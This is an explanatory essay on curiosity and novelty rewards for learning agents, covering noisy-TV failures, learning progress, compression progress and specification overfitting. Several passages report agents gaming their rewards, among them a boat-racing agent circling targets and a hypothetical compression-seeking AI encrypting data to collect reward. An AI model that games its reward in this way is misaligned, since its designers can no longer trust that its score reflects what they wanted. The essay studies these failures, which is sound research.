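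Burda and colleagues saw no such effect in their games, so they tested for it in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward only when it reached the goal. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents still reached the goal consistently if the run was long enough.

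The learned features helped little here, probably because the agent held the remote control. Features that capture the effects of the agent's own actions filter out leaves blowing in the wind, but not a picture that changes whenever the agent presses a button, because that picture seems to be under the agent's control.

Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error in their paper on random networks: too little experience, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or is too simple, and a training process that fails to find the best available model. Only too little experience is a good reason to explore. The limits of the model can be just as misleading as real randomness. A model too small to learn chess will keep making errors when predicting a grandmaster's moves, just as it would when predicting the noise on a television screen.

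### Predicting a fixed network

Random network distillation, that paper's method, gives the agent a different prediction task. A neural network with fixed random weights converts each picture into a list of numbers. A second network learns to produce the same numbers for the pictures the agent sees, and its error is the bonus. The same picture always produces the same numbers, and the second network can be large enough to match the first, so most of the remaining error should come from too little training on similar pictures.

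To check this, the researchers trained the second network on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of that digit the training set contained, the lower the network's error on new images of it. The bonus behaves much like a count, but it also carries over to similar images and doesn't require a table of counts.

The table below gives average final scores in six Atari games where rewards are hard to find. Ordinary curiosity here means a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen's features.

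| Game | Random network bonus | Ordinary curiosity | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with ordinary curiosity kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat some of the agent's actions at random, so near a doorway the model could not reliably predict whether one more step would take the agent through. The agent therefore kept earning reward for prediction errors there, an example of the noisy-TV problem. A new bonus, based on a prediction problem without this randomness, raised the score twentyfold, but it helped little or not at all in Gravitar,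 Solaris and Pitfall!.

Once agents with the new bonus had collected the rewards they could get reliably, they often went on to interact with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or slipping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. After a while, though, the agent learns little from surviving next to a skull, even if doing so may well be unusual.

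They also describe a puzzle that the bonus does not solve. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six locked doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To get through the last two doors, which stand one behind the other, the agent must leave two easier doors shut. The agent rarely saves its keys, because opening the easier doors earns an immediate reward. This is another case of deception, since the quickest way to collect reward uses up the keys needed to reach the end of the level.

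The fixed network always gives the same output for the same frame, but the frames themselves can still be random. Each frame of static is new to the second network, so how fast the bonus fades depends on how well that network generalizes from one frame of static to the next. The game experiments don't settle how fast it fades, because the randomness in them was in the effects of the agent's actions.

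NovelD, from 2021, keeps the fixed network but gives its largest bonus at the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar regions. Another approach trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. On random static, the models should all converge on the same average prediction, so the differences fade even though each model's error stays high. Other methods reward learning progress, which is how much a prediction improves rather than how wrong it is. Burda and colleagues consider this idea sound but computationally demanding.

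### Surprise search

*Surprise Search* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2016) brought surprise into evolutionary search. Its method keeps the set-up of novelty search but scores a robot by the distance between where it stops and the nearest predicted stopping point. To make these predictions, the program groups each generation's stopping places into clusters, matches each cluster with its counterpart in the previous generation, and assumes that the cluster will keep moving in the same direction by the same amount.

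Suppose the centre of a single cluster moves from (10,10) to (14,10). The program predicts (18,10) for the next generation. A robot that stops at (18,10) scores 0, even if no robot has ever been there, while one that returns to (10,10) scores 8. Novelty search would rank them the other way round, because earlier robots have already stopped near (10,10). Surprise search uses only the last two generations, so it can reward robots for returning to old places if the population was heading elsewhere. Unlike a curious agent, it predicts with a fixed rule that never improves.

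Surprise search and novelty search each had 50 runs in each of Lehman and Stanley's two mazes. In the hard maze, surprise search succeeded 49 times and needed 21,390 trials on average, while novelty search succeeded 48 times and needed 27,167. In the easier maze, surprise search succeeded 50 times and novelty search 49. Surprise search's performance collapsed when random points replaced the predicted ones, which shows that the predictions matter.

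Gravina and colleagues conclude that surprise search is faster and more robust than novelty search, but their evidence is thin. They report a statistically significant lead in speed over goal-seeking search, but not over novelty search. They also tried many numbers of clusters for each maze and kept the one that solved it most often, whereas novelty search ran with its 2011 settings. A safer conclusion is that, in these mazes, rewarding departures from expected behaviour works about as well as rewarding departures from past behaviour. The two searches do seem to explore differently, as surprise search evolved larger networks, with an average of 45 connections against 30 for novelty search.

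### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

The experiments so far began with a formula and looked at what it made agents do. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, PNAS, November 2026) also began with people exploring and asked which formulas fit their behaviour. The study used Crafter, a simple game modelled on Minecraft, in which players look for food and water, fight monsters and make tools. Some steps depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe, and a pickaxe to mine coal.

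Twenty-four adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no visible score. The researchers measured progress mainly by achievements, such as making a tool for the first time. They also trained 13 agents on each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent. One reward was based on entropy, one on novelty (the NovelD method) and one directly on achievements.

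The researchers calculated three quantities for each player. They described the state by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying and any gain in health, food, water or energy. Entropy measured the spread of visits over these states. They used log(1 + N) as a stand-in for information gain, where N is the number of times the player has tried an action in a state. This is another measure of rarity, because the first try adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10, whether or not the action has any effect.

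Empowerment, the third quantity, measures how much the player's choice of action determines what happens next. If four actions reliably lead to four different results, empowerment is 2 bits. If the player's actions make no difference, it is zero. Empowerment can be low even when entropy is high. If a button switches a television to a random one of its hundred channels, the pictures have an entropy of up to 6.6 bits, but the player controls only whether the picture changes, so empowerment is at most 1 bit.

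Adults who made more progress scored higher on all three quantities. Children who made more progress overall scored higher on entropy and empowerment but not on information gain, perhaps because they tried many actions that did nothing. The result for adults and information gain may not be robust, because the study's preprint reported significant correlations for entropy and empowerment only. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) is that preprint, and it covered the same number of adults and children.

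Entropy rose quickly at the start of play and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy could guide early exploration and empowerment later exploration. That fits what one would expect from the entropy formula, but they did not train any agents on empowerment because it takes too much computation at this scale.

Such correlations don't show that the players were seeking entropy or empowerment. They also come partly from how the measures are defined. A player who makes a pickaxe is carrying something new and so is in a new state, which means achievements tend to raise entropy. The empowerment score adds up all the states a player has met and treats untried actions as giving no control, so it also tends to grow with experience.

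None of the three formulas includes goals, but the children's remarks during play suggest that goals may matter. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as needing meat, reached more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8). This is only a hint, because there were just ten children and no experiment, and keen players may simply talk more about their goals.

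Adults made more progress than the agents trained on entropy or novelty on every measure, with about 2,700 actions each compared with a million for the agents. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the adults already knew what trees and axes are for and the agents had no prior knowledge. The novelty-trained agents did about as well as the children but covered less of the map.

The agents trained on entropy did worse than the other trained agents on all three quantities, including entropy itself. Lidayan and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the states used in the agents' reward and those used in their own measure of entropy. The reward depended on everything in view, including the exact positions of trees, whereas the researchers' measure kept only what a player can directly affect. An agent could therefore raise its reward through variation that the measure ignores,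 much as it could with a noisy television. The study did not test this explanation by training agents on the simplified states.

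## Novelty as what can still be learned

An agent rewarded for surprise can stay in front of a television showing random static even though it learns nothing there. Other formulas reward the learning itself. An observation or task scores well only while it changes what the learner believes, can do or can describe briefly, so the agent eventually gets no reward for random static or mastered tasks.

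The idea is almost as old as artificial curiosity. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) recounts that in 1990 he rewarded his first curious agents for prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor will improve wherever it does badly. In 1991 he began rewarding the improvement instead, using a second network that learned to forecast how much the predictor would change. Noise hardly changed the predictor in the long run, so the second network could learn to forecast little change from it.

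### Changes in belief

Information gain measures how far an observation moves the learner's beliefs. The learner gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h) before the observation and q(h) after it. The gain is the distance between the two sets of beliefs,

gain = Σ q(h) log₂ [q(h) / p(h)]

with the sum running over all hypotheses. Statisticians call this quantity relative entropy or the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

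Suppose a robot has a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides, and assigns each possibility a probability of one half. If the first toss comes up tails, the coin must be fair, and the robot gains 1 bit of information. If it comes up heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises only to two thirds, and the robot gains 0.08 bits. Once the robot has seen tails, every further toss still carries 1 bit of surprise, because the robot can't predict it, but the gain is zero because no toss can change the robot's beliefs about the coin. For the same reason, static yields no gain once the robot is certain that what it sees is static, and neither does a task it has mastered.

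Schmidhuber's group used this reward in 1995. Ten years later, Baldi and Itti called the same quantity Bayesian surprise and showed that it explained some patterns of human visual attention better than earlier measures.

However, information gain counts any fact the learner didn't know, even a useless one. If the robot's hypotheses are about what is printed on a page of 1,000 random digits, reading the page yields about 3,322 bits. The robot could keep gaining information from more pages like this without learning anything about the world outside the book.

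### Changes in success

Learning progress scores a task highly while the learner's performance on it is improving. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) uses it to decide what an agent should practise in Minecraft. The agent had five minutes of game time to obtain a requested item from a set of 107, ranging from dirt to diamond tools. Many of the items require others first.

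A common shortcut is to practise tasks with a middling success rate, on the assumption that they are neither too easy nor too hard. This assumption can be wrong. Jungle planks, for example, come only from jungles, so if the agent starts in a jungle in 20% of games, its success rate can't exceed 20%. The task will look hard but promising even after the agent has mastered it.

Kanitscheider and colleagues therefore measured how the success rate was changing. Comparing two measurements taken close together would mostly pick up noise, while comparing two taken far apart would miss recent changes. Their system instead keeps two moving averages for each task:

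fast ← fast + a × (latest success rate − fast)

slow ← slow + a × (fast − slow)

learning progress = |fast − slow|

The number a sets how quickly the averages move. Suppose it is 0.1, and the agent's success rate jumps from 0 to 50% and stays there. After ten updates, the fast average is 0.33 and the slow one 0.15, so measured learning progress is at its peak of about 0.17. After 50 updates, both averages are close to 0.5 and measured learning progress has fallen to 0.01. The measure therefore peaks after the real improvement is over.

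An impossible task, a mastered task and a bet on a coin toss all have steady success rates, so the two averages converge and the score falls toward zero. A run of luck can still raise the score, though. With one attempt per update, the coin bet would have an average gap of about 0.06, a third of the peak in the example. Using more attempts per update reduces this false progress.

The full system compensates for the lag by giving extra weight to changes at low success rates. An improvement from 0.01% to 5% counts for much more than one from 95% to 99.99%. The system devotes about 90% of practice to the fifth of tasks with the highest scores and spreads the rest over the other tasks.

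The table shows how many items the agent learned, which here means obtaining them in more than 5% of attempts.

| How the system chose tasks | Extra reward for collecting items | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 17 |
| At random | For every item | 43 |
| At random | Only for items the agent could not yet obtain reliably | 70 |
| By learning progress, counting only gains | As above | 79 |
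| By learning progress, counting gains and losses | As above | 82 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra reward, which is itself a novelty bonus. It rewards new items within a single game and, in its later form, stops rewarding items the agent has learned over the whole of training. Learning progress added 12 more items, but no run tested it without the bonus. Each row also reports only a single run, because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, though the researchers report little variation between runs.

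*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compared 24 rewards by training models of an environment on the experience each reward produced. In visual tasks made of recombined parts, the models that transferred best came from rewards for novelty both within an episode and over a lifetime. Measures of rarity can therefore still be useful alongside measures of learning.

The last two rows of the Minecraft table differ by only three items, but counting only gains made training unstable. If the agent happened to improve at collecting saplings, the system sent it to the surface more often. It then improved at other surface items too, so the system gave it even more practice there. Meanwhile it forgot how to work underground, and the system did not react because a falling success rate scored zero. Only 24 of the 107 items were surface items, so the total dropped sharply, then recovered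 after another 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. Counting losses as well as gains sends the agent back to practice a skill as soon as its success rate starts to fall.

Learning progress does not distinguish valuable skills from worthless ones. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent could rearrange cutlery indefinitely, because every new arrangement is something it can learn. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and decide what success means. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) argues that, across the field, agents may choose their own experience, but an engineered signal still defines what counts as development.

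### Changes in description length

Compression progress measures learning by how many bits the learner needs to describe everything it has observed. The total has two parts:

total bits = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model

The reward is the total number of bits before learning minus the total after it. Suppose a robot presses a switch 1,000 times and records whether a light is on after each press. Storing the list as it stands takes 1,000 bits. The robot then learns that the light is on after odd presses and off after even ones, except that a loose contact reverses the result at random about one time in ten. If the rule takes 50 bits to write down and the exceptions take 469, the new total is 519 bits, and the robot is rewarded for 481 bits of progress.

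Memorizing the exceptions would earn the robot no further reward, because the 469 bits would move from the data into the model and the total would still be 519. Likewise, memorizing the page of random digits earns no reward, because it only moves 3,322 bits from the data into the model. Information gain and learning progress usually lack this safeguard because neither counts the size of the model.

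Schmidhuber requires the old and new models to be tested on the same data. Otherwise, a robot could lower its average number of bits per picture by sitting in the dark, where every picture is easy to describe, without improving its model. When both models are tested on the same data, the robot soon stops getting reward for darkness because its model can't describe the dark pictures in any fewer bits, and it never gets reward for white noise because the model can't compress it.

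What counts as noise depends on the learner. A very short program can compute every digit of π, but a learner that searches only for statistical patterns will never predict the digits better than by guessing, so it has no more to learn from them than from random noise.

An AI rewarded for compression gain would earn extremely large rewards from some data that isn't worth much. According to *unforeseen maximum*, an article on the Alignment Forum, Schmidhuber proposed at the 2009 Singularity Summit that compression gain was the best and most moral goal for an AI. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would build devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the keys. If a million bits look random to the AI until it receives a 256-bit key, it can then describe them in a few hundred bits and collect a reward of nearly a million.

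### Choosing before the effort is spent

A learner can calculate any of these rewards only after it has done the learning. The rewards can therefore be used to judge whether past practice was worthwhile, but an open-ended learner has to decide what to practice next. This is Herrmann and Schmidhuber's main objection to all three formulas. They argue that trying everything to see what works would take too many resources, and that training on everything a system generates can also degrade the system.

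One approach is to learn to predict progress, as Schmidhuber's second network did in 1991, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber give three reasons why this is difficult. A task that was once instructive may have nothing left to teach, so the correct prediction keeps changing. Each example of progress may take a whole training run to produce. And when a model improves after training on many batches of data, it is hard to tell which items caused the improvement.

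In *Position*, a conference version of the argument, Schmidhuber and Herrmann therefore define interestingness as a forecast: "the expected future compression progress under further engagement". The question is then whether past progress helps predict future progress.

### Description length as a function of computing time

To answer this in general, Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat all data as strings of bits. They join a new object to the learner's compressed history and ask how much shorter the combined string can get. The object may be pure noise, or it may contain a pattern of its own. In the most interesting case, the object and the history each help shorten the other, as when a bilingual inscription helps scholars decipher texts they couldn't read before.

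The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No general method can find that program, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber instead consider the shortest program that prints the string within a given number of steps. As the step limit increases, the length of this program can fall but never rise.

The fastest program for printing the first million decimal digits of π stores them all, which takes about 3.3 million bits. A far shorter program can calculate the digits if it has enough time. On a graph of the shortest program's length against the computing time allowed, the line therefore stays flat at about 3.3 million bits and then drops sharply. Each such drop represents a discovery, because more computing has revealed a regularity that less computing could not exploit.

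A string's sophistication is the number of bits of structure in its shortest description, leaving out the random detail. If nothing shorter describes the switch data, their Kolmogorov complexity is 519 bits but their sophistication is 50. A random string has high complexity and almost no sophistication, while π has little of either. Sophistication therefore measures how much of a string's description a learner could understand, excluding what it could only memorize.

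Herrmann and Schmidhuber apply the same idea to neural networks. A network that memorizes its training data adds about one bit to its own description for every bit it saves in describing the data, so the total length stays about the same. The total drops when the network finds a rule that covers many examples. Researchers can estimate the total from the area under the training loss curve.

### Why long gaps are a bad sign

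Suppose the total description has stopped shrinking. Let m be the size of the model at the last discovery, t the size of model that the search has reached since then, and k the best total so far, all in bits. The difference t − m is the stagnation length. Leaving out some terms that depend on the logarithm of the string's length, the chance of any further discovery is

chance ≈ 2^−(t − m)

The formula comes from counting strings, assuming for now that all strings of the same length are equally likely. A string whose structure ends at m bits has k − m bits left for random detail, so there are about 2^(k − m) such strings. If a string has more structure to find, its model needs at least t bits, since the search has already covered smaller models. That leaves at most k − t bits for random detail, so there are only about 2^(k − t) such strings. Dividing the second number by the first gives the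 formula.

In the switch example, the last discovery had a model of 50 bits. If the search has since reached models of 53 bits, the gap is 3 bits and the chance of finding more is about 1 in 8. At 60 bits, the gap is 10 bits and the chance is about 1 in 1,024.

These numbers are a better guide to the trend than to the actual odds. For a string of 1,000 bits, the logarithm is about 10, as large as the gap, so the omitted terms could change the result considerably. The theorem is much more informative when the gap is large compared with this logarithm.

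### What the world is assumed to be like

The equal treatment of strings of the same length comes from what Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the length prior, under which the data are bits typed at random. They compare it with the algorithmic prior, under which the randomly typed bits are programs and the data are what those programs print. Strings with short programs are then more likely, because random typing is more likely to produce a short program than a long one.

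Under both priors, the chance of a further discovery falls exponentially with the gap in length between the best description and the models the search has reached, but expected progress is much greater under the algorithmic prior. Suppose the best description is 100 bits longer than those models, so a discovery could save up to 100 bits. Under the length prior, a discovery would save about 2 bits on average. Under the algorithmic prior, savings of almost any size up to 100 bits are about equally likely, so the average is about 50 bits, or 25 times as much. Another discovery is also about 99 times more likely under the algorithmic prior, which makes expected progress about 2,475 times as much (25 × 99).

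The researchers also tried the speed prior, which penalizes programs for running time as well as length. Under this prior, the expected progress after any gap is practically zero, because the search would almost certainly have already found any better description.

So a learner can't estimate its prospects from its record alone. It also has to assume something about where its data come from, and two reasonable assumptions can give estimates that differ by a factor of thousands. Under these priors, though, the best object to continue with, among those that are otherwise alike, is the one that yielded a discovery most recently.

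In this theory, the size of the last discovery and the number of earlier ones hardly matter. Herrmann and Schmidhuber contrast this with practical methods such as that of Kanitscheider and colleagues, which mainly use the size of recent progress. The difference is small because old progress also fades from the two moving averages. In the earlier example, a jump of 50 percentage points left a score of only 0.01 after 50 updates, so a modest but more recent improvement could easily score higher.

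### Three simple computers

The theory measures effort by converting the size of a model into computing time. It does this with the busy beaver function, which gives the largest number of steps that a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Using it lets the theorems hold regardless of which computer runs the programs, but most of the running times involved are physically impossible.

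Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore checked the results on three very simple kinds of computer, each of which can in principle run any program:

- A 2-tag system repeatedly removes two symbols from the front of a word and adds others at the end, following fixed rules. They ran about 120 million sets of rules.
- Rule 110 updates a row of cells according to the state of each cell and its two neighbours. They used a ring of 512 cells and about 34 million starting patterns.
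- Brainfuck is a programming language with eight one-character instructions. They left out the instruction for reading input and ran all programs of up to 11 instructions, about 2.3 billion in total.

Each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. When several programs produced the same output, the researchers recorded how the length of the shortest one fell as the time limit rose. They then calculated how much further it fell, on average, after a given number of steps without improvement.

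On all three computers, the remaining progress shrank as the gap grew, and recent progress was a better sign of further progress under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior. Results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in theory because real running times grow much more slowly than the busy beaver function. On Rule 110, the speed prior's results were closer to those of the algorithmic prior. Almost nothing runs quickly on that computer, so penalizing slow programs makes less difference.

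The agreement is encouraging because the three computers work so differently. But some of the decline was probably inevitable, because a Brainfuck program of 11 instructions can't get shorter many times, and after a long gap fewer steps remain before the limit. The experiments also include no learner that chooses between objects, so they support the forecast but don't test whether following it would help a learner acquire more.

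### What such a learner would abandon too early

A learner guided by recent progress would do badly with anything that yields no progress for a long time and then a great deal. The theory allows for such objects, because every possible pattern of plateaus and drops belongs to some string. Patterns with long plateaus before a late drop are possible, though rare under the priors Herrmann and Schmidhuber chose.

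Rare mistakes add up in open-ended learning. If a learner drops 1,000 unrelated objects, each with a gap of 10, it is right to drop nearly all of them, but on average about one would have led to another discovery. Whether that loss matters depends on what the discovery would have made possible, and compression progress does not measure that.

The real world may also contain more of these objects than the priors suggest. Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention biology, the weather, the Mandelbrot set and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules produce elaborate patterns. In such cases each discovery tends to reveal more puzzles, and they expect a long record of progress to be a better guide than the date of the latest success. They have not formally worked out which kind of prior would favour such objects. Gravity is an example from the history of science. Schmidhuber treats Newton's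 law and Einstein's general relativity, which came more than two centuries later, as successive gains in compression.

A plateau can also reflect the learner more than the object. The theorems concern the shortest possible description for a given effort, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated system stays close to it. A statistical learner studying π would be far from that description, so its lack of progress would not be evidence of how simple the digits are. Similarly, a Minecraft agent without an iron pickaxe makes no progress at mining diamonds, however long it tries, but may learn quickly once it has one.

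Herrmann and Schmidhuber answer some of these cases by noting that a learner can use what it knows about the content. An agent that recognizes a mathematical proof can expect slow, steady discoveries and keep studying it, while one that recognizes noise can give up early. In their terms, the agent chooses a different prior for each kind of object. This would presumably help most when the learner has seen how similar objects turned out, and least with the first object of a new kind.

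A cruder protection is to keep giving stalled tasks a little practice. The Minecraft system does this by reserving a small share of practice for tasks outside the top fifth. Its bonus also rewards the agent for obtaining any item it can't yet obtain reliably, even if it hasn't been making progress with that item. An agent that happens to find diamonds while holding the right pickaxe is therefore still rewarded for mining them.

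## How a learner comes to fit the formula instead of its purpose

Each kind of novelty score can fail in its own way. A robot scored by distance may wander across empty ground, a curious agent may sit watching static, and an agent that follows learning progress may keep rearranging cutlery. In each case the learner gets a high, correctly calculated score but learns little that anyone wanted it to learn.

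Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Among robots learning to navigate, stopping somewhere new is a decent sign of skill. Once a program selects robots for stopping somewhere new, it also keeps those that do so without any skill.

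### Specification overfitting

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes requirements from specifications. A requirement is something people want from a system, such as fairness, and a specification is a dataset or formula that stands in for it. Nobody can observe fairness directly, so whoever writes the formula has to assume which observable quantities indicate it, and may be wrong. Specification overfitting occurs when improving a system on one such formula makes it worse at its main task or on other formulas.

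In open-ended learning, the requirement is interestingness and the specification is the novelty formula. Roth and colleagues' definition doesn't quite fit, because it is meant for systems with a main task, such as classifying images, and an open-ended learner has no main task at which it could get worse. Often nothing gets worse, and the score keeps rising after the learner has stopped acquiring anything useful. For open-ended learning, the definition therefore has to be widened to mean scoring well on the written measure while failing at what the measure was meant to represent.

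Fitting the formula instead of its purpose differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data and so makes few errors on that data but many on new data. Testing on new data reveals overfitting but would not reveal a bad novelty formula. For example, a robot whose novelty score depends on the direction it faces can score just as well in any other maze by turning on the spot.

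The failure also differs from reward hacking, which *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines as actions that earn high reward but that the designers did not intend. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race. This was clearly a failure because the designers wanted the boat to finish. Nobody has specified what an open-ended learner should produce, so calling its output trivial takes a judgement. The failure can also occur without any single agent exploiting anything. In novelty search, each robot just drives somewhere and stops, and the problem is which robots the program keeps. The two failures overlap when a novelty score is an agent's reward, as with a curious agent that keeps changing the channel on a noisy television.

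### Five ways for the score and the purpose to separate

The description used to measure novelty may omit what matters. Designers have to choose a few measurements, usually before anyone has seen what the learner can produce. Suppose a program designs chairs and describes each one by its height, width and weight. A folding chair gets the same three numbers as a rigid chair of the same size and weight, so it doesn't count as new if the rigid chair is already in the archive. Meanwhile, the archive fills with chairs that are slightly taller or heavier than earlier ones.

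A learner may be able to produce trivial variations easily and without limit. A novelty score usually doesn't account for how much effort an artifact took or what it could lead to, so a chair that is a centimetre taller counts as novel just as a new kind of joint does. The maze without outer walls had the same flaw.

Noise may receive a high novelty score, as it does with the noisy television. Selection adds a subtler version of this problem when the measurements contain random error. If 100 artifacts are equally novel and the error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest measured score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. A program that keeps the top few artifacts is then choosing them by their measurement error.

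As a finite space of behaviours fills up, the differences between neighbouring behaviours shrink. If behaviours are points spread evenly over a square one metre wide, 100 of them lie about 10 centimetres apart and 10,000 lie about 1 centimetre apart. The program still ranks new behaviours and keeps the best, however small the differences have become. In Lehman and Stanley's 2008 version, the archive's entry threshold doesn't prevent this, because it drops whenever the archive stops gaining entries.

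A system that builds complex things out of simple ones runs out of parts. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) calculates how quickly this happens. If every entity consists of ten entities from the level below, a world with a million basic parts has room for 100,000 entities at the first level, 10,000 at the second and only one at the sixth. Selection also works less well near the top because there are few entities to choose from, so chance has more influence on what survives.

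Finally, researchers may use the same formula to drive the search and to evaluate it. If they judge a run by its novelty scores, each of the other four problems looks like success. The folding chair's absence doesn't show in the results, and the thousandth slightly taller chair raises the total.

### A budget of 1,000 trials

Easy variations can displace learning, as an invented example shows. A learner has 1,000 trials. A new skill takes 10 trials to learn and scores 1, while a trivial variation on something the learner can already do takes 1 trial and scores 0.3. If the learner uses every trial on new skills, it learns 100 of them and scores 100. If it uses every trial on variations, it scores 300 and learns no new skills.

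The learner's choice depends on the score per trial, which is 0.1 for a skill and 0.3 for a variation. It would choose skills if a variation scored less than 0.1. At 0.05, for instance, 1,000 variations would total only 50 points. The designer could instead raise the score for a skill, but it would have to exceed 3 for skills to score more per trial than variations at 0.3.

The score for variations might also fall as they accumulate. If each one scores 1% less than the one before, the score drops below 0.1 after 110 variations. The learner then has 890 trials left, enough for 89 skills. An archive has a similar effect in an enclosed maze, but not in an open space.

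This calculation suits a learner that tries to maximize its total score and knows in advance how many trials a skill will take. A learner that plans only a trial or two ahead might never learn a skill, even if variations score only 0.05, because the first nine trials score nothing. Novelty search ranks artifacts instead of adding up their scores. A finished skill scoring 1 would outrank every variation, but the search has to reach it first, and even variations scoring 0.05 will outrank intermediate attempts that don't look new.

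### How the loop makes the error grow

An open-ended learner makes its next artifacts from the ones it kept, so even a slight bias toward trivial artifacts can build up. In an ordinary classifier, a bad metric also leads to a bad model, but it doesn't change the training examples.

Suppose an archive starts with equal numbers of trivial and useful artifacts, and that offspring are always of the same kind as their parents. If trivial artifacts have 10% more offspring in each round, they outnumber useful ones by about 2.6 to 1 after 10 rounds and 117 to 1 after 50. Real runs are less regular, because useful artifacts can have trivial offspring and vice versa, and because crowding may lower the score of whatever has become common. But in this calculation, a bias that would be hard to notice in any single round is enough for trivial artifacts to dominate the archive.

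Skipping skills also means that later ones take more trials to learn. For example, a skill might score 1 and depend on three others that score nothing by themselves, with each of the four taking 10 trials. A learner that already has the three can learn the fourth in 10 trials, earning 0.1 points per trial. One that spent its time on variations would need 40 trials, earning 0.025 points per trial, so it would earn more from further variations even if they scored only 0.03 per trial. Correcting the formula late in a run may therefore not be enough, because the learner will lack the artifacts it needs to produce the interesting ones.

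### Variation, innovation and emergence

Adding measurements to a description can fix particular omissions, but Banzhaf and colleagues point to a more general limit. They classify novelty relative to a model, which describes what kinds of things a system contains and how those things can change. They distinguish three levels of novelty by how much of the model has to change to accommodate something new.

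| Level | What changes | In biology | In an economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | A value within the model | A finch's beak gets longer | The price of a product rises |
| Innovation | The model, which needs a new type or relationship | A new species appears | A new product comes on the market |
| Emergence | The set of concepts used to write models | Single cells first form organized multicellular bodies | People first pool their resources and form a company |

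Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended only if it can keep producing innovation or emergence. A moving car changes constantly, but the number and kinds of its parts stay the same, so its changes count only as variation. Emergence happens only once for each new concept. For example, the first multicellular body requires a new level of organization in the model, but later kinds of body are innovations within that level.

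A behaviour description is a rather small model in this sense. If it lists the positions of the objects a household robot can move, it represents every possible outcome as a set of positions, so the formula can register only changes in position. Suppose the robot ties two sticks together to reach a jar on a high shelf. It has made a tool, but the description records only that two sticks and a jar are in new places, so knocking all three onto the floor might score just as well.

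A learner may still produce innovations that its formula does not measure. The score in Lehman and Stanley's mazes did not measure new nodes and connections in the robots' networks, but these additions survived when they helped robots reach new places. A fixed description is therefore most harmful when an innovation has no immediate effect on the measured numbers, or when something easier has the same effect.

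A richer description can represent more changes, but it still has a limit. If the designer adds a measurement for whether objects are tied together, the robot's tool becomes one more variation. Banzhaf and colleagues make a similar point about new species, which fall outside a model only if the model does not already include them. Their scheme is therefore awkward as a test of open-endedness, because a researcher who starts with a crude model will count many changes as innovations. With a description made of raw pixels, every visible change counts as variation, because the description can already represent it.

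Compression progress may be a partial exception, because it can reward a learner for forming a new concept that makes past data easier to describe. But the learner gets no reward for the concept until it has data that the concept helps to describe.

### Does novelty escape deception?

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search cannot be deceived because it has no target, which is literally true. But the people running it do have a purpose, such as finding the exit of a maze or collecting stepping stones for later. They use novelty as a proxy for that purpose, and following the proxy can lead the search away from it. Although the score has no target point, the choice of measurements also determines which kinds of difference are rewarded. Measuring novelty by where a robot stops, for example, in effect sets a goal of spreading out over the floor.

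The evidence supports a narrower version of their claim. In the enclosed hard maze, novelty search avoided the dead ends that trapped goal-seeking search. Elsewhere, it seems to fail by overfitting the novelty formula. It keeps finding behaviors that score as novel but are of little use. This differs from deception, in which a search gets stuck because the next step would lower its score.

Better measurement also affects the two problems differently. In Stanley's view, a more accurate measure of resemblance would only have hindered the search for the Picbreeder skull. In the maze, novelty search did far better when the description recorded where robots stopped instead of their distance from the goal. Giving up the goal therefore removes one source of error but makes the choice of description more important.

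### A measure the search never saw

Researchers cannot tell from the novelty score alone whether a learner is still acquiring useful skills, so they need a second measure that is not used to select or reward anything. They should choose it before the run and track it alongside the score, ideally with a control run that selects at random on the same budget. Suppose a household robot earns 50 points of novelty in its first month and can by then do 20 of 100 chores that the search never used. In the second month it earns another 50 points but can do only one more chore. The small gain in chores suggests that the robot has largely stopped acquiring useful skills, even though its novelty score is rising as fast as before.

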